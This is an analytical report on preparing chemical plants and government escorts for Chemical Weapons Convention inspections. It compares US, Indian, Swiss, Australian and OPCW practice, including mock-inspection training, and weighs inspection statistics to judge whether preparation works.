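BIS leaves it to the company to identify its trade secrets, and warns that it will not treat anything else as confidential business information. If a control-room screen shows the yield of a reaction, an escort who doesn't know that the figure is secret has no reason to object when an inspector writes it down. So before the inspectors arrive, someone who knows the process has to walk the tour route, go through the records, and list everything a competitor would want.

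The first companies to host inspectors found fairly simple ways to protect what they had listed. Brock (2000), in *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, testified for Congress's audit office about the first seven companies. One moved barrels of unrelated chemicals into a storeroom. Another covered the labels on pipes, and a third set every control-room screen to show something harmless before the inspectors came in. Some wrote summary sheets because the raw production data would have revealed too much.

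Company officials told the auditors that these measures had worked. But they said this only a few months after the inspections, and a company may not find out quickly that a secret has leaked.

Companies may not disclose some information on their own authority. The government protects national security information, and inspectors may not see technology on the military export-control list unless the State Department agrees. American law also requires an FBI representative on every host team to guard against espionage. BIS has discussed with industry the use of "blinding" software to restrict what the inspectors' analysis of samples can reveal.

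### Where a plant site ends

BIS publishes lessons from earlier inspections so that companies can learn from the problems that arose. The clearest example comes from the first 18 months after American industry inspections began in May 2000, when BIS and the inspection teams disagreed several times about how much of a site inspectors could see.

Many American chemical complexes contain several businesses behind one fence, and only one of them may have anything to declare. If the declaration names the whole complex, inspectors can reasonably expect to see all of it.

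BIS responded with fuller orientation tours and guidance on how to draw the boundary. Its test is "operational control", which means roughly who is responsible for the budget, profits and production plan. Suppose a complex has a solvents business and a flame-retardant business, each with its own managers and budget, and only the second makes a Schedule 2 chemical. The company can declare only the flame-retardant business and shared facilities such as the medical centre. It should also give the declared area its own name, so that inspectors know before they arrive that the site covers only part of the complex.

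By 2006 BIS considered the disputes settled, and several sites had successfully defended boundaries drawn in this way. BIS partly credited the inspectors, who had become better at explaining why they wanted access.

The advice has since become more generous to inspectors:

| Subject | 2004 edition | Current edition |
|---|---|---|
| A complex with several operators | Should declare less than the area inside the fence | May do so, but the boundary is typically the fence or property line |
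| Support for the boundary | An explanation, for example with organisation charts | Official documents |
| What inspectors can normally see on the tour | Units and facilities connected with the declared activity | All areas of the declared site |

The older handbook advised companies to keep the declared area as small as possible, to prevent irrelevant questions. BIS does not explain why it changed its advice. Perhaps it found that a small declared area led to more questions overall.

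### Consent or a warrant

An American company can refuse to let the inspectors in, at least until a court intervenes. The Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006) explains that the act Congress passed in 1998 lets the government require companies to provide access. But the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes against unreasonable searches, so the government needs the company's consent or a warrant.

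BIS asks for consent when it notifies the company of the inspection. Under the older handbook, the company had four hours to reply to a fax. If it refused or did not answer, BIS sent a team to obtain an administrative warrant, a court order that allows a regulatory inspection without suspicion of a crime. The current handbook still provides for a warrant but sets no deadline for the reply.

British and German escorts don't need the company's consent, because the law already gives them authority over it. In the United States, a company has to decide beforehand who may give consent and make sure that person can be reached at short notice. A Schedule 2 site may get as little as 48 hours' notice, so four hours spent looking for the right lawyer would use up a twelfth of the time.

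A company probably gains little by refusing an inspection. The inspection could still go ahead under a warrant, and the company would have spent part of its preparation time arguing with the officials who are supposed to protect its secrets.

### Mock inspections and the training of host teams

BXA held mock inspections at one Schedule 1 facility and one Schedule 2 facility before its inspection rules took effect, about a decade after the American trial inspection of 1989. Little is known about their design. In its annual report for fiscal 1999, BXA lists "conducting mock inspections" among its activities, but does not say who played the inspectors, how long the exercises lasted or what went wrong. It also lists hiring, training and certifying staff to host inspections, but does not describe the course or what candidates had to do to pass.

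The Defense Department also ran exercises. Its Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which escorts inspectors at military sites, wrote in a 2003 fact sheet that it helped prepare American facilities through assistance visits and "practical exercises". The agency did not specify whether any of the exercises took place at commercial plants or whether anyone played an inspector.

Commerce officials probably learned more from working beside the agency's escorts. By January 2003 the OPCW had made 340 visits and inspections at the Defense Department's chemical weapons sites, compared with 28 inspections in the chemical industry. The early host teams at commercial plants usually had six to eight members from Commerce and the agency, plus the FBI representative. A new Commerce escort could therefore watch colleagues who had handled far more inspections. In 2006 BIS planned to take over the agency's part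 of the work by the end of the year, because its staff had gained enough experience. It also planned to cut one or two people from each team.

Of the first seven companies inspected, at least one held an internal practice inspection before it received notice of the real one, and another trained the employees who might meet the inspectors. Brock mentions both only as items in the companies' costs.

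### What hosting costs

An American company must report its total inspection costs to BIS within 90 days of an inspection. BIS would like companies to itemize these costs but doesn't require it. Each year, the government reports the total cost for industry to Congress.

The first seven companies reported costs of $6,000 to $107,000. The auditors could not check these figures, and the companies had counted different things. One included the cost of its original declaration and briefing executives at headquarters. Another stopped production for safety reasons and counted the lost business. Several counted only their costs from notification to the inspectors' departure. A company that rehearsed early and reported the expense could therefore look less efficient than one that did nothing until it was notified.

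By 2006 the average cost was about $24,000, 55 per cent below what BIS had expected in 1999. BIS attributed the saving partly to good preparation. In the 2025 supporting statement, the average is $11,928 over 21 inspections, and the government spends another $24,731 on each.

These figures are poor evidence that preparation helped, though it may well have. The average halved again after 2006, even though early visits had become rare by then. A simpler explanation is that inspections became less demanding. Almost all inspections in 2000 were first inspections of Schedule 2 sites, while 70 per cent of those in 2005 were shorter inspections of Schedule 3 sites.

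The only published number from the mock inspections seems too high for today's inspections. The Commerce Department estimates that each inspection takes a company 577 hours, an average that a footnote attributes to the two exercises. At the department's own rate of $56.52 an hour, those hours would cost about $32,600, nearly three times what companies report. The department also writes that the hours reflect companies' reports, but that would put the companies' average cost at only about $21 an hour, implausibly low for engineers and managers. More likely, most of the 577 hours come from rehearsals at the two most demanding kinds of site.

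BIS could test its belief that preparation helps with records it should already have. It knows which sites received an early visit, and it has a cost report from every site that hosted inspectors. For each type of site, it could check whether those that received an early visit spent less or finished sooner than those that didn't.

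## Courses for escort officers in India, Switzerland and the OPCW

Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States publish very little about what they teach their escorts. India's National Authority CWC (NACWC) has put its introductory manual for escort officers, *Chemical Industry Inspections*, online. The manual has no date, but it gives the number of member states as 180, so it probably dates from about 2006.

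India needed more escorts by then. Inspectors came 26 times in the nine years up to 2005 and 12 times in 2006 alone, according to the National Authority CWC's *Verification*, an overview of inspections in India. From 2006 to 2019 India received about 20 inspections a year, more than twice as many as Britain. In 2014 and 2017 it reached the treaty's limit of 20 a year for Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs combined.

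### The Indian syllabus

The manual gives an escort team five functions:

- make sure that the inspection runs smoothly and satisfactorily;
- arrange the inspectors' reception, customs and immigration clearance, transport and lodging, and organise the inspection at the site;
- keep the inspection within its mandate and the treaty;
- protect the site's confidential information and interests;
- clear up doubts and ambiguities that arise during the inspection.

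The fifth function requires an escort to be more than a go-between. Indian law requires the officer to give inspectors any clarification they need to resolve an ambiguity, and the manual tells officers to consult the plant's staff first. An escort who doesn't know why a reactor has double-walled pipes therefore has to find someone who does, while the inspectors are still on site.

A checklist at the back of the manual turns the functions into 11 steps. Many simply follow the usual course of an inspection, but some give the escorts more specific tasks:

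- **After the notification.** Appoint a chief escort officer and a team, and inform the plant, the state government's industry officials and the district magistrate, who heads the local administration. Arrange customs papers, airport passes, hotels and travel.
- **Before the inspectors reach the plant.** Send an advance team. Study the site's past declarations, its inspection history and its facility agreement, if it has one.
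- **At the plant.** Accompany two groups of inspectors, one in the plant and one in the records room, and then meet to clear up open points.

Much of the checklist is travel administration, because the escorts have 12 hours to get the inspection team to the plant. Every team enters India through Delhi, and the plant may be at the other end of the country. The manual's sample notification lists four inspectors with about 150 kilograms of equipment. If the escorts book a domestic flight that cannot carry the equipment, they may miss the deadline.

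Because the inspectors divide into two groups at one step, the escort team needs at least two people who can work without the chief escort officer beside them. One of the two needs to be comfortable with production records.

The sample notification and a matching sample mandate concern an invented firm, Advanced Chemicals Ltd. The notification names one of the inspectors as Bushir Matu Butser, but the mandate spells the first name "Busher", probably because of a typing error. Escorts at the airport have to catch this kind of mismatch, so an instructor could hand both papers to a class and ask what is wrong with them.

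One of the manual's tables also wrongly limits a Schedule 2 inspection to 48 hours, although the main text correctly gives 96. An escort who relied on the table might book hotel rooms for half the time needed, or tell the inspectors on the second evening that they had to stop.

The manual also reproduces OPCW guidance on a dispute that a new escort may not foresee. If a plant's safety rules are stricter than the OPCW's, the host has to either provide whatever the inspectors need to meet them or waive them. For example, if a plant requires a type of respirator that the inspectors do not carry, the escort has to find enough for the whole team or persuade the plant to make an exception. If the two sides cannot agree, the inspection team's leader refers the question to the Director-General in The Hague.

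### When inspectors ask to see more

Inspectors concentrate on the declared plants, but under the sample mandate they must ask for access to other parts of the site if they need to clear up an ambiguity, such as whether anyone is making a Schedule 1 chemical. Escorts should therefore expect such requests and not treat them as hostile.

The manual's instructions for handling these requests depend on the type of site:

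| Site | What the escort should do |
|---|---|
| Schedule 2, with a facility agreement | Follow the agreement, which sets the limits of access |
| Schedule 2, without one | Judge the request against the OPCW's model agreement and the managed access rules in Part X of the Verification Annex |
| Schedule 3 or OCPF | Reach a mutual agreement with the inspectors, taking the site's confidentiality concerns into account |

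For Schedule 2 and 3 sites, the manual also lists the areas that inspectors may normally see. These include where raw materials arrive, the outside of the reactors, the pipes from the reactors to storage or further processing, the control equipment, and the waste areas.

Suppose inspectors at a Schedule 2 plant notice a pipe that runs from the declared reactor into a locked building outside the declared plant. The pipe is on the list, so they can follow it as far as the wall. The facility agreement determines whether they can enter the building. If the site has no facility agreement, the escort could propose a measure from Part X, such as covering the equipment for an unrelated product and letting one inspector in to see where the pipe ends.

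At an OCPF, the host has more freedom to refuse because access to the building depends on agreement. But inspectors record unresolved ambiguities in their report, and the OPCW later takes them up with the national authority, so a refusal may lead to weeks of correspondence. The escort has to weigh that against allowing a few minutes of controlled access.

The manual is much weaker on how to negotiate. It recommends a "formal process" for disputes over access and confidentiality but does not describe one. A new escort learns where to find the rule, but not who at the company can approve access, what to offer first or how long the inspectors can reasonably wait. The British practice challenge inspections showed that hosts need to settle these points in advance.

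### The advance team

Under the checklist, some of the escorts reach the site one or two days before the inspection to learn about the site and its confidentiality rules. In NACWC's newer overview, this advance team also prepares the company for the inspection and works on the opening briefing. The purpose of the visit has apparently expanded from informing the escorts to coaching the company as well.

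Both uses are valuable. An escort who has already walked the route knows which door leads to an unrelated project and which manager tends to answer before thinking, and the company hears an outsider's reaction to its briefing while it can still change the slides.

Sending an advance team also leaves fewer escorts to prepare to meet the inspectors in Delhi, since some have to be at the plant at the same time. With only 48 hours' notice, the advance team would have to leave almost at once, but today's longer notice gives it more time.

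### Swiss and Australian advice on conduct

Spiez Laboratory and the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO) ran Switzerland's September 2025 course for companies, but it also gives a good idea of how Swiss escorts work. The two bodies and the defence ministry's international relations office supply the three to five members of the escort team. The mix makes sense because the team needs people who know the companies, the chemistry and the treaty. But Switzerland receives only two to four inspections a year, so the officials have few chances to practise working together.

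The Swiss national authority sums up one of its aims as "no uncertainties – no (pending) issues". An inspection falls short of this aim even if it leaves no uncertainty, only a smaller question for the company to answer by letter.

The course's advice to company staff is brief:

- Be friendly and open, but remember that inspectors are neither enemies nor friends.
- Be polite and honest, and support what you say with documents.
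- Explain what the inspectors ask about and no more ("no storytelling").
- If in doubt about documents, show them to the escorts first, so that they can pick out the relevant information.
- Give inspectors unimpeded access as far as their mandate requires it.

The warning against storytelling is sensible because each extra remark gives inspectors something else to check. If an inspector asks what a vessel is for, "it neutralises waste acid" is a complete answer. An engineer who adds that a customer once wanted to make a fluorine compound in it raises a new subject and may also reveal the customer's plans. Experts who are proud of their plant probably find this advice hardest to follow.

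Showing documents to the escorts first puts a lot of responsibility on them. They have to decide quickly which details the inspectors need and which the company can black out, so they must know both the mandate and the process. The inspectors will notice the delay and may wonder what the escorts removed.

The laboratory tells companies that the better they prepare, the shorter the inspection will be. It says this is based on experience but gives no figures.

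Australia puts more emphasis on openness. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's *Inspection Information for Producers and Users of Chemicals* advises companies to use the opening briefing to set a tone of openness. But its checklist also includes clearing sensitive papers out of offices, covering sensitive displays and providing a shredder, so a well-prepared Australian plant would probably look much like a Swiss one.

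The Australian office usually sends two escorts, who visit the plant before the inspection to settle the arrangements and explain the process. Two is the minimum. An escort has to be present at every interview, and if the inspectors split into two groups, each group needs an escort and a company employee, so neither escort is free to phone headquarters or read a doubtful document.

Escorts and companies also have to plan for more time than the treaty's limits suggest. The Australian office warns that a 24-hour inspection can have inspectors on site for two or three working days, because they usually work the site's normal hours and need time to write up their findings. A plant manager who sets aside only one day may be unavailable for their final questions.

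### Officials who play the inspectors

The OPCW teaches escorts from many countries at once, and its courses include mock inspections, unlike the Indian manual or the Swiss lectures. The latest course took place in Kuala Lumpur. Abdul (2026) announced it in *Statement by H.E. Dato' Roseli Abdul, Permanent Representative of Malaysia* as a course on declarations and inspections for South-East Asian states, to be held from 22 to 24 April 2026.

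It drew 33 participants from 11 countries and was the OPCW's first in-person course of this kind since 2022, according to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness* (2026). Regulators and company representatives acted as inspectors at a working plant, where they reviewed declarations, questioned staff and managed the inspection themselves. The OPCW also tried grouping countries with similar chemical industries and inspection duties so that participants could compare problems they shared.

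The OPCW had used this method for at least a decade. In October 2015 it held a three-day course for Asian escorts in Doha, with two days of lectures and a one-day mock inspection at a Qatar Petrochemical Company plant. The OPCW's *Training of Inspection Escorts in Asia held in Qatar* (2015) describes the exercise as a chance to both conduct and receive an inspection. The following March, a course in The Hague drew participants from 36 states (OPCW, 2016), who played inspectors at two Dutch plants, Huntsman and Croda. A second Doha course, in October 2016, also included mock inspections, according to the OPCW's (2016) report on its opening.

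The OPCW's *Call for Nominations for a Training Course* (2019) includes a provisional timetable for the September 2019 course in The Hague. The first three days were to be mostly about declarations. On Thursday, participants would learn how inspections work and what escorts do, then spend 90 minutes in groups preparing for the mock inspection. The mock inspection would take place at a chemical plant on Friday from 9:00 to 13:30. After lunch, participants would have half an hour to discuss it and review the answers to a set of questions.

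The Dutch national authority found the plant, and Melono (2019), in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General at the Training Course*, thanked the authority for making possible a course that ran from declarations to inspections. The OPCW had opened the course to the chemical industry the year before, but only four of the 37 participants in 2019 came from industry, according to the OPCW's *Update on Events Organised by the Technical Secretariat* (2020).

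| Course | Participants | Mock inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Doha, October 2015 | 53 from 17 states | One day at a petrochemical plant |
| The Hague, March 2016 | 41 from 36 states | At two Dutch chemical plants |
| The Hague, September 2019 | 37 from 35 states | Up to four and a half hours at a Dutch chemical plant |
| Kuala Lumpur, April 2026 | 33 from 11 states | At a working plant |

### What the other role teaches

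An escort who plays an inspector, for example at a plant that makes unlisted chemicals, learns how the host's behaviour looks to inspectors.

The official starts with a declaration that gives little more than an address, some product codes and a production range, so it is hard to know where to begin without a clear briefing. The official will probably remember this when a company at home wants to limit its briefing to ten slides on company history.

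In the plant, the official, acting as an inspector, asks about a covered vessel, and the manager replies that it is confidential. The official would have found this answer perfectly reasonable as an escort, but now feels the suspicion that the British and Japanese guides warn about.

In the records room, the official chooses two months and asks for the daily logs. One file arrives immediately, but the other takes 40 minutes. The manager knows that a colleague went to the wrong cupboard, but the official can't tell a slow search from a missing file. An escort who has experienced that delay will be quicker to explain the next one.

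Finally, the official has to write the findings and can include only what the evidence supports. A friendly manager's assurance is not enough to confirm a production figure.

Playing an inspector should also make an escort better at protecting the company. An inspector who asks to enter a warehouse may only need to know that it contains no reactors. An escort who has had to check for this as a mock inspector can offer a look from the doorway, which lets the inspector see that there are no reactors without seeing the labels on the drums. Someone who has only practised as an escort is more likely to argue about whether the inspectors may go in.

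However, a participant who plays an inspector all morning does not practise an escort's tasks, such as checking a mandate, objecting to a question or calming a nervous plant manager. The 2015 course in Doha aimed to cover both sides. A simple improvement would be to play the same scene twice, such as the request to enter the warehouse, and have participants swap roles in between.

Group size is a bigger problem, because the classes are far larger than a real inspection team. In 2019, if all 37 participants had taken turns leading the questioning at the plant, each would have had about seven minutes, or less if the morning included the bus ride. Most must have spent much of the exercise watching. The 2016 course used two plants, with about 20 people at each, which would have helped.

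### Mock inspections online

Because of the pandemic, the exercise moved from the plant to an online course. The OPCW's *Training Course on Fulfilling Declarations and Inspections Obligations* announced a course for March and April 2021 with a month of self-paced study and two live sessions, one of them a mock inspection. The OPCW offered each session at two times of day, presumably to accommodate distant time zones.

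The OPCW kept teaching online after the travel restrictions ended. It taught officials and company representatives online again in 2022 (OPCW, 2022), and its *Call for Applications for an Online Training Course* (2023) announced another course for early 2024. In April 2025 the mock inspection and a question-and-answer period shared one three-hour session, according to the OPCW's *Call for Applications for an Online Training Course* (2025).

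An online session can still teach people to read a declaration, choose which months to check and draft findings. It also costs little, so a small national authority can take part without a travel budget. But participants can't see a covered vessel, wait outside a locked door or practise deciding on the spot which way to lead the group, and these are the situations that reading prepares an escort for least.

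Applicants for the 2025 course first had to complete four e-learning modules, including one on preparing for and receiving an inspection, and fill in a self-assessment. This should free the live sessions for practice instead of an introduction to the treaty.

### Did the participants become better escorts?

The published evidence is mostly about whether participants liked the courses. Participants in Doha in 2015 found the mock inspection useful. Raja Subramaniam of Malaysia's national authority, which hosted the Kuala Lumpur course, called its practical nature particularly valuable. The OPCW's report on the 2019 course instead praises the exercises with the OPCW's new software for declarations.

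The 2019 timetable included an introduction to an evaluation process, and each participant had to prepare an action plan to carry out at home. The course set aside half an hour for the plans at the end of the last day, less than a minute per participant. The OPCW has not published results showing whether participants carried out their plans or whether their next inspections went better.

A proper evaluation would be difficult, even though the OPCW holds much of the information needed. Its inspection reports must describe how well the host cooperated, and the 2019 application form included a question about how many inspections the applicant's country had received. But many countries have few inspections to compare. Melono noted that only 92 of the 193 member states had declared any relevant facilities or activities for 2018, so some participants may never escort an inspection team. The Kuala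 Lumpur approach of grouping similar countries should make it easier to give people training they will use.

The courses also reach few escorts in each country. In 2019 a state could nominate at most two people, only one of them from its national authority, and neither could have already taken a similar course. By 2025 the OPCW accepted people who had taken one at least five years earlier. An official who attends therefore has to pass the experience on to colleagues. Applicants for the 2021 course had to plan an activity to carry out before, during and after the course. A mock inspection at a plant in their own country would be a good choice, with colleagues who normally escort inspectors playing the inspectors.

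## What the national practices share and whether preparation works

National authorities prepare sites in broadly similar ways, but they differ in when they visit and how much they can require of a company. In the table, "none described" means no such practice appears in public documents, though the authority may still have one.

| Country | Visit before notification | Visit after notification | Escorts | What companies must do by law | Has anyone played the inspectors? |
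|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | UK National Authority, at newly declared Schedule 2 sites and larger Schedule 3 producers | On request, mainly at OCPFs | Two officials and a chemist from Porton Down | Give access, answer formal demands, keep records if told to | Only in practice challenge inspections |
| Germany | None described | None described | BAFA, at routine industry inspections | Keep continuous records, balance Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals yearly, help before, during and after an inspection | In trials in 1989 and 1990 |
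| Japan | METI, at Schedule 2 sites | METI and NITE, at any site where necessary | METI and NITE | Submit declarations, accept inspection | None described |
| United States | BIS, on request, apparently rare now | Host team, on request | BIS-led host team with an FBI representative | Submit declarations, keep records, brief the inspectors, report costs | In the 1989 trial, two mock inspections by 1999 and challenge exercises |
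| India | None described | NACWC advance team | NACWC officers | Accept inspectors and a government escort | In challenge exercises |
| Switzerland | None described, but courses for companies | None described | Three to five officials from three bodies | Accept inspection under a chemicals ordinance | In challenge exercises |

The national practices share a focus on evidence more than behaviour. BIS says the four most important steps are checking the declaration, writing the opening briefing, identifying confidential information and having the records ready. The UK National Authority lists all four in nearly the same words. METI's surveys cover the same topics, and India's advance team works on the briefing. In all six countries, a government official also acts as an intermediary between the inspectors and the company.

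Hardly any country rehearses routine inspections with someone playing the inspectors. Nearly all the evidence on whether preparation works is therefore about guidance and visits rather than mock inspections.

National laws explain some of the differences. German escorts can give companies binding orders, so BAFA has less need to persuade them. American officials need consent or a warrant, so BIS presents its handbook as optional and sends help only to companies that ask for it.

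The number of sites also limits advance visits, since a small office can visit a few dozen sites but not several hundred. At the end of 2024, 229 Schedule 2 sites and 4,441 OCPFs worldwide were open to inspection, according to OPCW (2025). Inspectors inspected 18 per cent of the Schedule 2 sites that year and 3 per cent of the OCPFs, so an advance visit to a Schedule 2 site is about six times as likely to be followed by an inspection within a year. This supports the British and Japanese practice of visiting Schedule 2 sites first.

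How often a country is inspected probably affects how it organizes its escort team. Japan, which receives far more inspections than Switzerland, has a specialist institute to support its escorts, while Switzerland borrows officials from three offices.

### What inspectors find

Uncertainties, the most serious findings, are too rare to show which hosts are well prepared. The OPCW recorded none in 2012 or 2024, and in 2017 and 2018 it met its aims at every inspection. The next most serious finding, an "issue requiring further attention", is more informative. The figures below come from OPCW (2013), OPCW (2018), the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019) and the 2025 report.

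| Year | Industry inspections | Inspections with such issues | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 219 | 19 | 8.7% |
| 2017 | 241 | 23 | 9.5% |
| 2018 | 241 | 13 | 5.4% |
| 2024 | 200 | 11 | 5.5% |

Minor discrepancies are far more common. In 2018 inspectors recorded observations marked "gather further information" at 180 of 241 inspections, or 75 per cent. In 2024 they recommended fuller declarations after 108 of 200 inspections, or 54 per cent. If the two figures count the same thing, as seems likely, declarations have improved a good deal.

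Inspectors visited 14 sites in 2010, five in 2018 and three in 2024 that turned out not to be open to inspection. The three visits in 2024 resulted from errors in the declarations. An official who had checked the figures with the company beforehand might well have prevented them. The OPCW has tried to reduce these cases through training and its own checks, but the number had already dropped to six by 2011 and then varied between four and nine until 2018.

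The closest public measure of time on site is the "inspector day", which is one inspector's work for one day. It evidently includes more than the inspection itself, since an OCPF inspection lasts at most 24 hours but took almost ten inspector days in 2018.

| Kind of site | Inspections in 2018 | With issues requiring further attention | Inspector days per inspection, 2018 | Inspector days per inspection, 1997–2018 |
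|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 1 | 19.6 | 17.4 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 9 | 23.4 | 23.3 |
| Schedule 3 | 19 | 0 | 10.3 | 15.1 |
| OCPF | 169 | 3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |

Inspections of Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs had become shorter or used fewer inspectors by 2018. Better preparation may have helped, but the OPCW had also been trying to make inspections more efficient. In September 2016 it introduced new report templates for Schedule 1, 2 and 3 inspections, which it says reduced time on site. Schedule 2 inspections, which get most of the national authorities' effort, took as many inspector days in 2018 as they had on average since 1997. Sampling, which adds about two inspectors to a team, may have offset any reduction.

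### Why clean national records don't settle the matter

Britain, Japan and the United States all report that their inspections have gone well, and the UK National Authority credits much of this to preparation. But almost every site in these countries gets some preparation, even if only a guide and a telephone call. Nobody has set aside a group of unprepared sites for comparison, and no government would want to, because a failed inspection would embarrass it.

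Comparing inspection results at visited and unvisited sites would be misleading. In 2018, inspectors found issues in 21 per cent of Schedule 2 inspections and 2 per cent of OCPF inspections, surely because Schedule 2 sites have more to declare and a harder records check to pass. These sites are also the most likely to get an early visit, so the comparison could make it look as if visits cause problems.

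Luck can also produce a clean year. If 5.5 per cent of inspections lead to an issue, an average host with nine industry inspections, the number Britain had in 2024, has a 60 per cent chance of no issues. One would therefore expect Britain's good result that year from an average host as well as a competent one.

Japan's record could be much stronger evidence. At the rates in the table of yearly findings, about 380 inspections would normally produce between 20 and 36 issues. If Japan has had none, luck can't explain it. But METI says only that it completed the inspections without problems, which may mean only that none ended in an uncertainty. METI could settle this by publishing the number of issues.

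A poorly prepared site can also end up with a clean report. The state can agree to extend an inspection if inspectors still have doubts when time runs out, and the site can correct mistakes in the draft findings. A plant that took two days to find its invoices may therefore look the same in the statistics as one that had them ready.

Much of the praise also comes from those with a stake in the result, including the British government in its annual reports and the Swiss officials who prepare companies.

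The low cost of American inspections is also weak evidence that preparation works because of the forecast used for comparison. In 2006, BIS partly credited preparation for actual costs being lower than a 1999 forecast of $54,172 per site. BXA's *Final Regulatory Flexibility Analysis* (1999) explains that this forecast came from mock inspections, which BXA had held only at the two most demanding kinds of facility, so actual costs would probably have been far below the forecast even if nobody had prepared.

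A fair test is possible, but it would have to measure minor discrepancies. The OPCW and several national authorities could choose at random which OCPFs got a preparatory visit. They would need about 200 inspections in each group, or two years of the OPCW's work worldwide, to show reliably that visits cut minor discrepancies from 54 to 40 per cent. Showing that visits halved the rate of serious issues from 5.5 per cent would take about 800 in each group, or eight years' work. Going without a visit would not harm most sites in the comparison group, because they could usually correct a wrong product code in their next declaration. The test would also have to include visits made before companies submit their declarations, since a later visit can't prevent a mistake in a declaration the OPCW already has.

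Preparation very probably helps with things that a site either has or lacks on the day, such as production logs, a map or someone who can explain the declaration. The evidence so far does not show whether a visit achieves more than a good checklist, or whether a mock inspection achieves more than a visit.

### Does rehearsal teach sites to hide things?

Preparation might also do harm. A sceptic could argue:

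1. Preparation tells a site what inspectors look for and what they will ask.
2. A site that is breaking the treaty can use this knowledge to hide the evidence.
3. Inspectors have too little time to find what a well-prepared site has hidden.
4. The officials who prepare the site want a clean report, so they will not stop it.

If all four claims are true, preparation makes inspections less likely to catch a violation, and a clean report from a rehearsed site is weaker evidence of compliance than one from a site taken by surprise.

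Sites learn what inspectors look for because BIS and METI both publish lists of suspicious features. The BIS handbook suggests that companies "hide in place" by planning routes and presentations that draw no attention to a sensitive area. This is meant to protect trade secrets, but it would work just as well to hide a reactor that makes something prohibited. However, anyone can read these documents online, so a rehearsal with an official would mainly give a cheating company practice at answering questions.

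How much the knowledge helps a site depends on what the site has to hide. An employee can empty a medicine cabinet of nerve agent antidotes in ten minutes. Removing a corrosion-resistant reactor with its pipes and scrubbers in the ten days before an inspection is much harder, and the site would have to explain the gap. Falsifying three years of production records would take even longer.

The claim about time is weaker than it looks, because inspectors choose what to examine and a plant cannot learn their choice by rehearsing. Suppose an OCPF made a prohibited chemical during one month last year and falsified that month's logs. Inspectors who pick three months at random have a 25 per cent chance of including that month. If the plant had done this in four different months, they would have about a 75 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

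Even if inspectors pick the right month, they can detect a false log only if it conflicts with other evidence, and it may not if the plant also bought the raw materials off the books. But a secret batch would also use steam and electricity, and BIS tells Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs to expect spot checks of utility reports. A large batch might show up in those reports, though a small one would probably be indistinguishable from normal monthly variation.

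Rehearsal teaches people to avoid sounding evasive, and a liar can learn that as well as an honest manager. Another common reply, that evasive answers make inspectors ask more questions, therefore doesn't answer the objection. Clumsy hosts do draw more questions this way, as the Japanese company found when it refused to discuss an ordinary reactor. But inspectors should give little weight to how relaxed a well-rehearsed host seems.

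The claim about officials is usually wrong when a company cheats without its government's knowledge, because officials who discover the violation would share the blame if they didn't stop it. It is right when the government itself is cheating, because the escorts then work for the violator and have considerable influence. In the United States, for example, BIS host teams decide which areas inspectors may enter, within the terms of the treaty. Swiss escorts ask to see doubtful documents before inspectors do.

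Inspectors can find evidence even when a government is uncooperative, as they did in Syria. The OPCW inspects a Syrian military research centre under a special decision that provides for sampling and access to every room. In November 2018 its inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical there, and six years later Syrian officials had still not given them enough technical information to resolve the issue. Practice at answering questions would not have removed the chemical from the findings. But ordinary industry inspections rarely include sampling; only six of the 200 in 2024 did.

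The objection is therefore fairly weak against preparation that helps a site find its records and explain its equipment. Such help gives a cheating company little that it could not get from a public manual, and it helps the many honest companies a good deal. The objection is much stronger against advice on steering inspectors, which national authorities should stop giving. Inspectors can ask for another way to check a machine that a company openly covers, but they may never know to ask about a building that the company quietly planned the tour to miss.

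A clean inspection report is not strong evidence of compliance when a government is complicit or the violation is small and brief. A host that has prepared well may make the report look like stronger evidence than it is.

### How skills fade

Most plants that host inspectors are doing so for the first time. The table uses OPCW totals up to the end of 2018 and inspection rates for 2024.

| Kind of site | Inspections, 1997–2018 | Different sites inspected | Share that were repeat inspections | Average wait at the 2024 rate |
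|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 303 | 38 | 87% | 2½ years |
| Schedule 2 | 868 | 403 | 54% | 5½ years |
| Schedule 3 | 488 | 404 | 17% | 37 years |
| OCPF | 2,144 | 1,895 | 12% | 32 years |

A manager who hosts one inspection at an OCPF will probably retire before the next. The OPCW's selection method makes this more likely, because a Schedule 3 site or OCPF that has already been inspected is less likely to be chosen again. Among these sites, the ones with inspection experience are therefore the least likely to need it soon.

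Escorts get more practice than plant staff, but the amount varies widely by country. In 2018 seven countries received half of all industry inspections. Another 36 countries shared the rest, about three each, and 37 countries with sites open to inspection received none. An official in one of those 37 countries could spend a whole posting as an escort without meeting an inspector.

Combining inspections into one trip saves money but concentrates escorts' practice in a short period. In 2024 the OPCW carried out 54 missions that covered more than one inspection. If a country receives three inspections a year and all three fall within the same fortnight, an escort on leave at that time misses the whole year's experience.

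Lack of practice affects rare procedures most. From 2015 to 2018, the OPCW took and tested samples at about ten industry inspections a year. From 2020 to 2023 it did so only twice in total, so even the inspectors had little recent practice, and a site hosting sampling in 2024 could not assume that anyone present had done it recently.

Some of what people forget is easy to write down. BIS advises companies to keep the records from each inspection in a central place so that new employees can see what inspectors reviewed and which questions came up.

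Escorts probably lose their judgement about how much access to give inspectors unless they keep practising, in mock inspections if necessary. For plant staff, the best time to practise is after notification of an inspection, when they know who will host the inspectors and will not have time to forget what they practised.

### What rehearsal costs a small firm

A large chemical company can lend five people to a rehearsal for two days without much trouble. At a firm with 30 employees, the five people needed may include the owner, the only chemist and the only person who understands the stock system. BXA acknowledged in 1999 that inspections could impose hidden costs on small businesses in particular, by taking people away from profitable work, but it could not estimate those costs and did not know how many of the roughly 2,000 companies under its rules were small.

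The US government has not relaxed its reporting requirements for small firms. The 2025 *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* says that most American chemical plants are large businesses and that the information required is the minimum for a company of any size.

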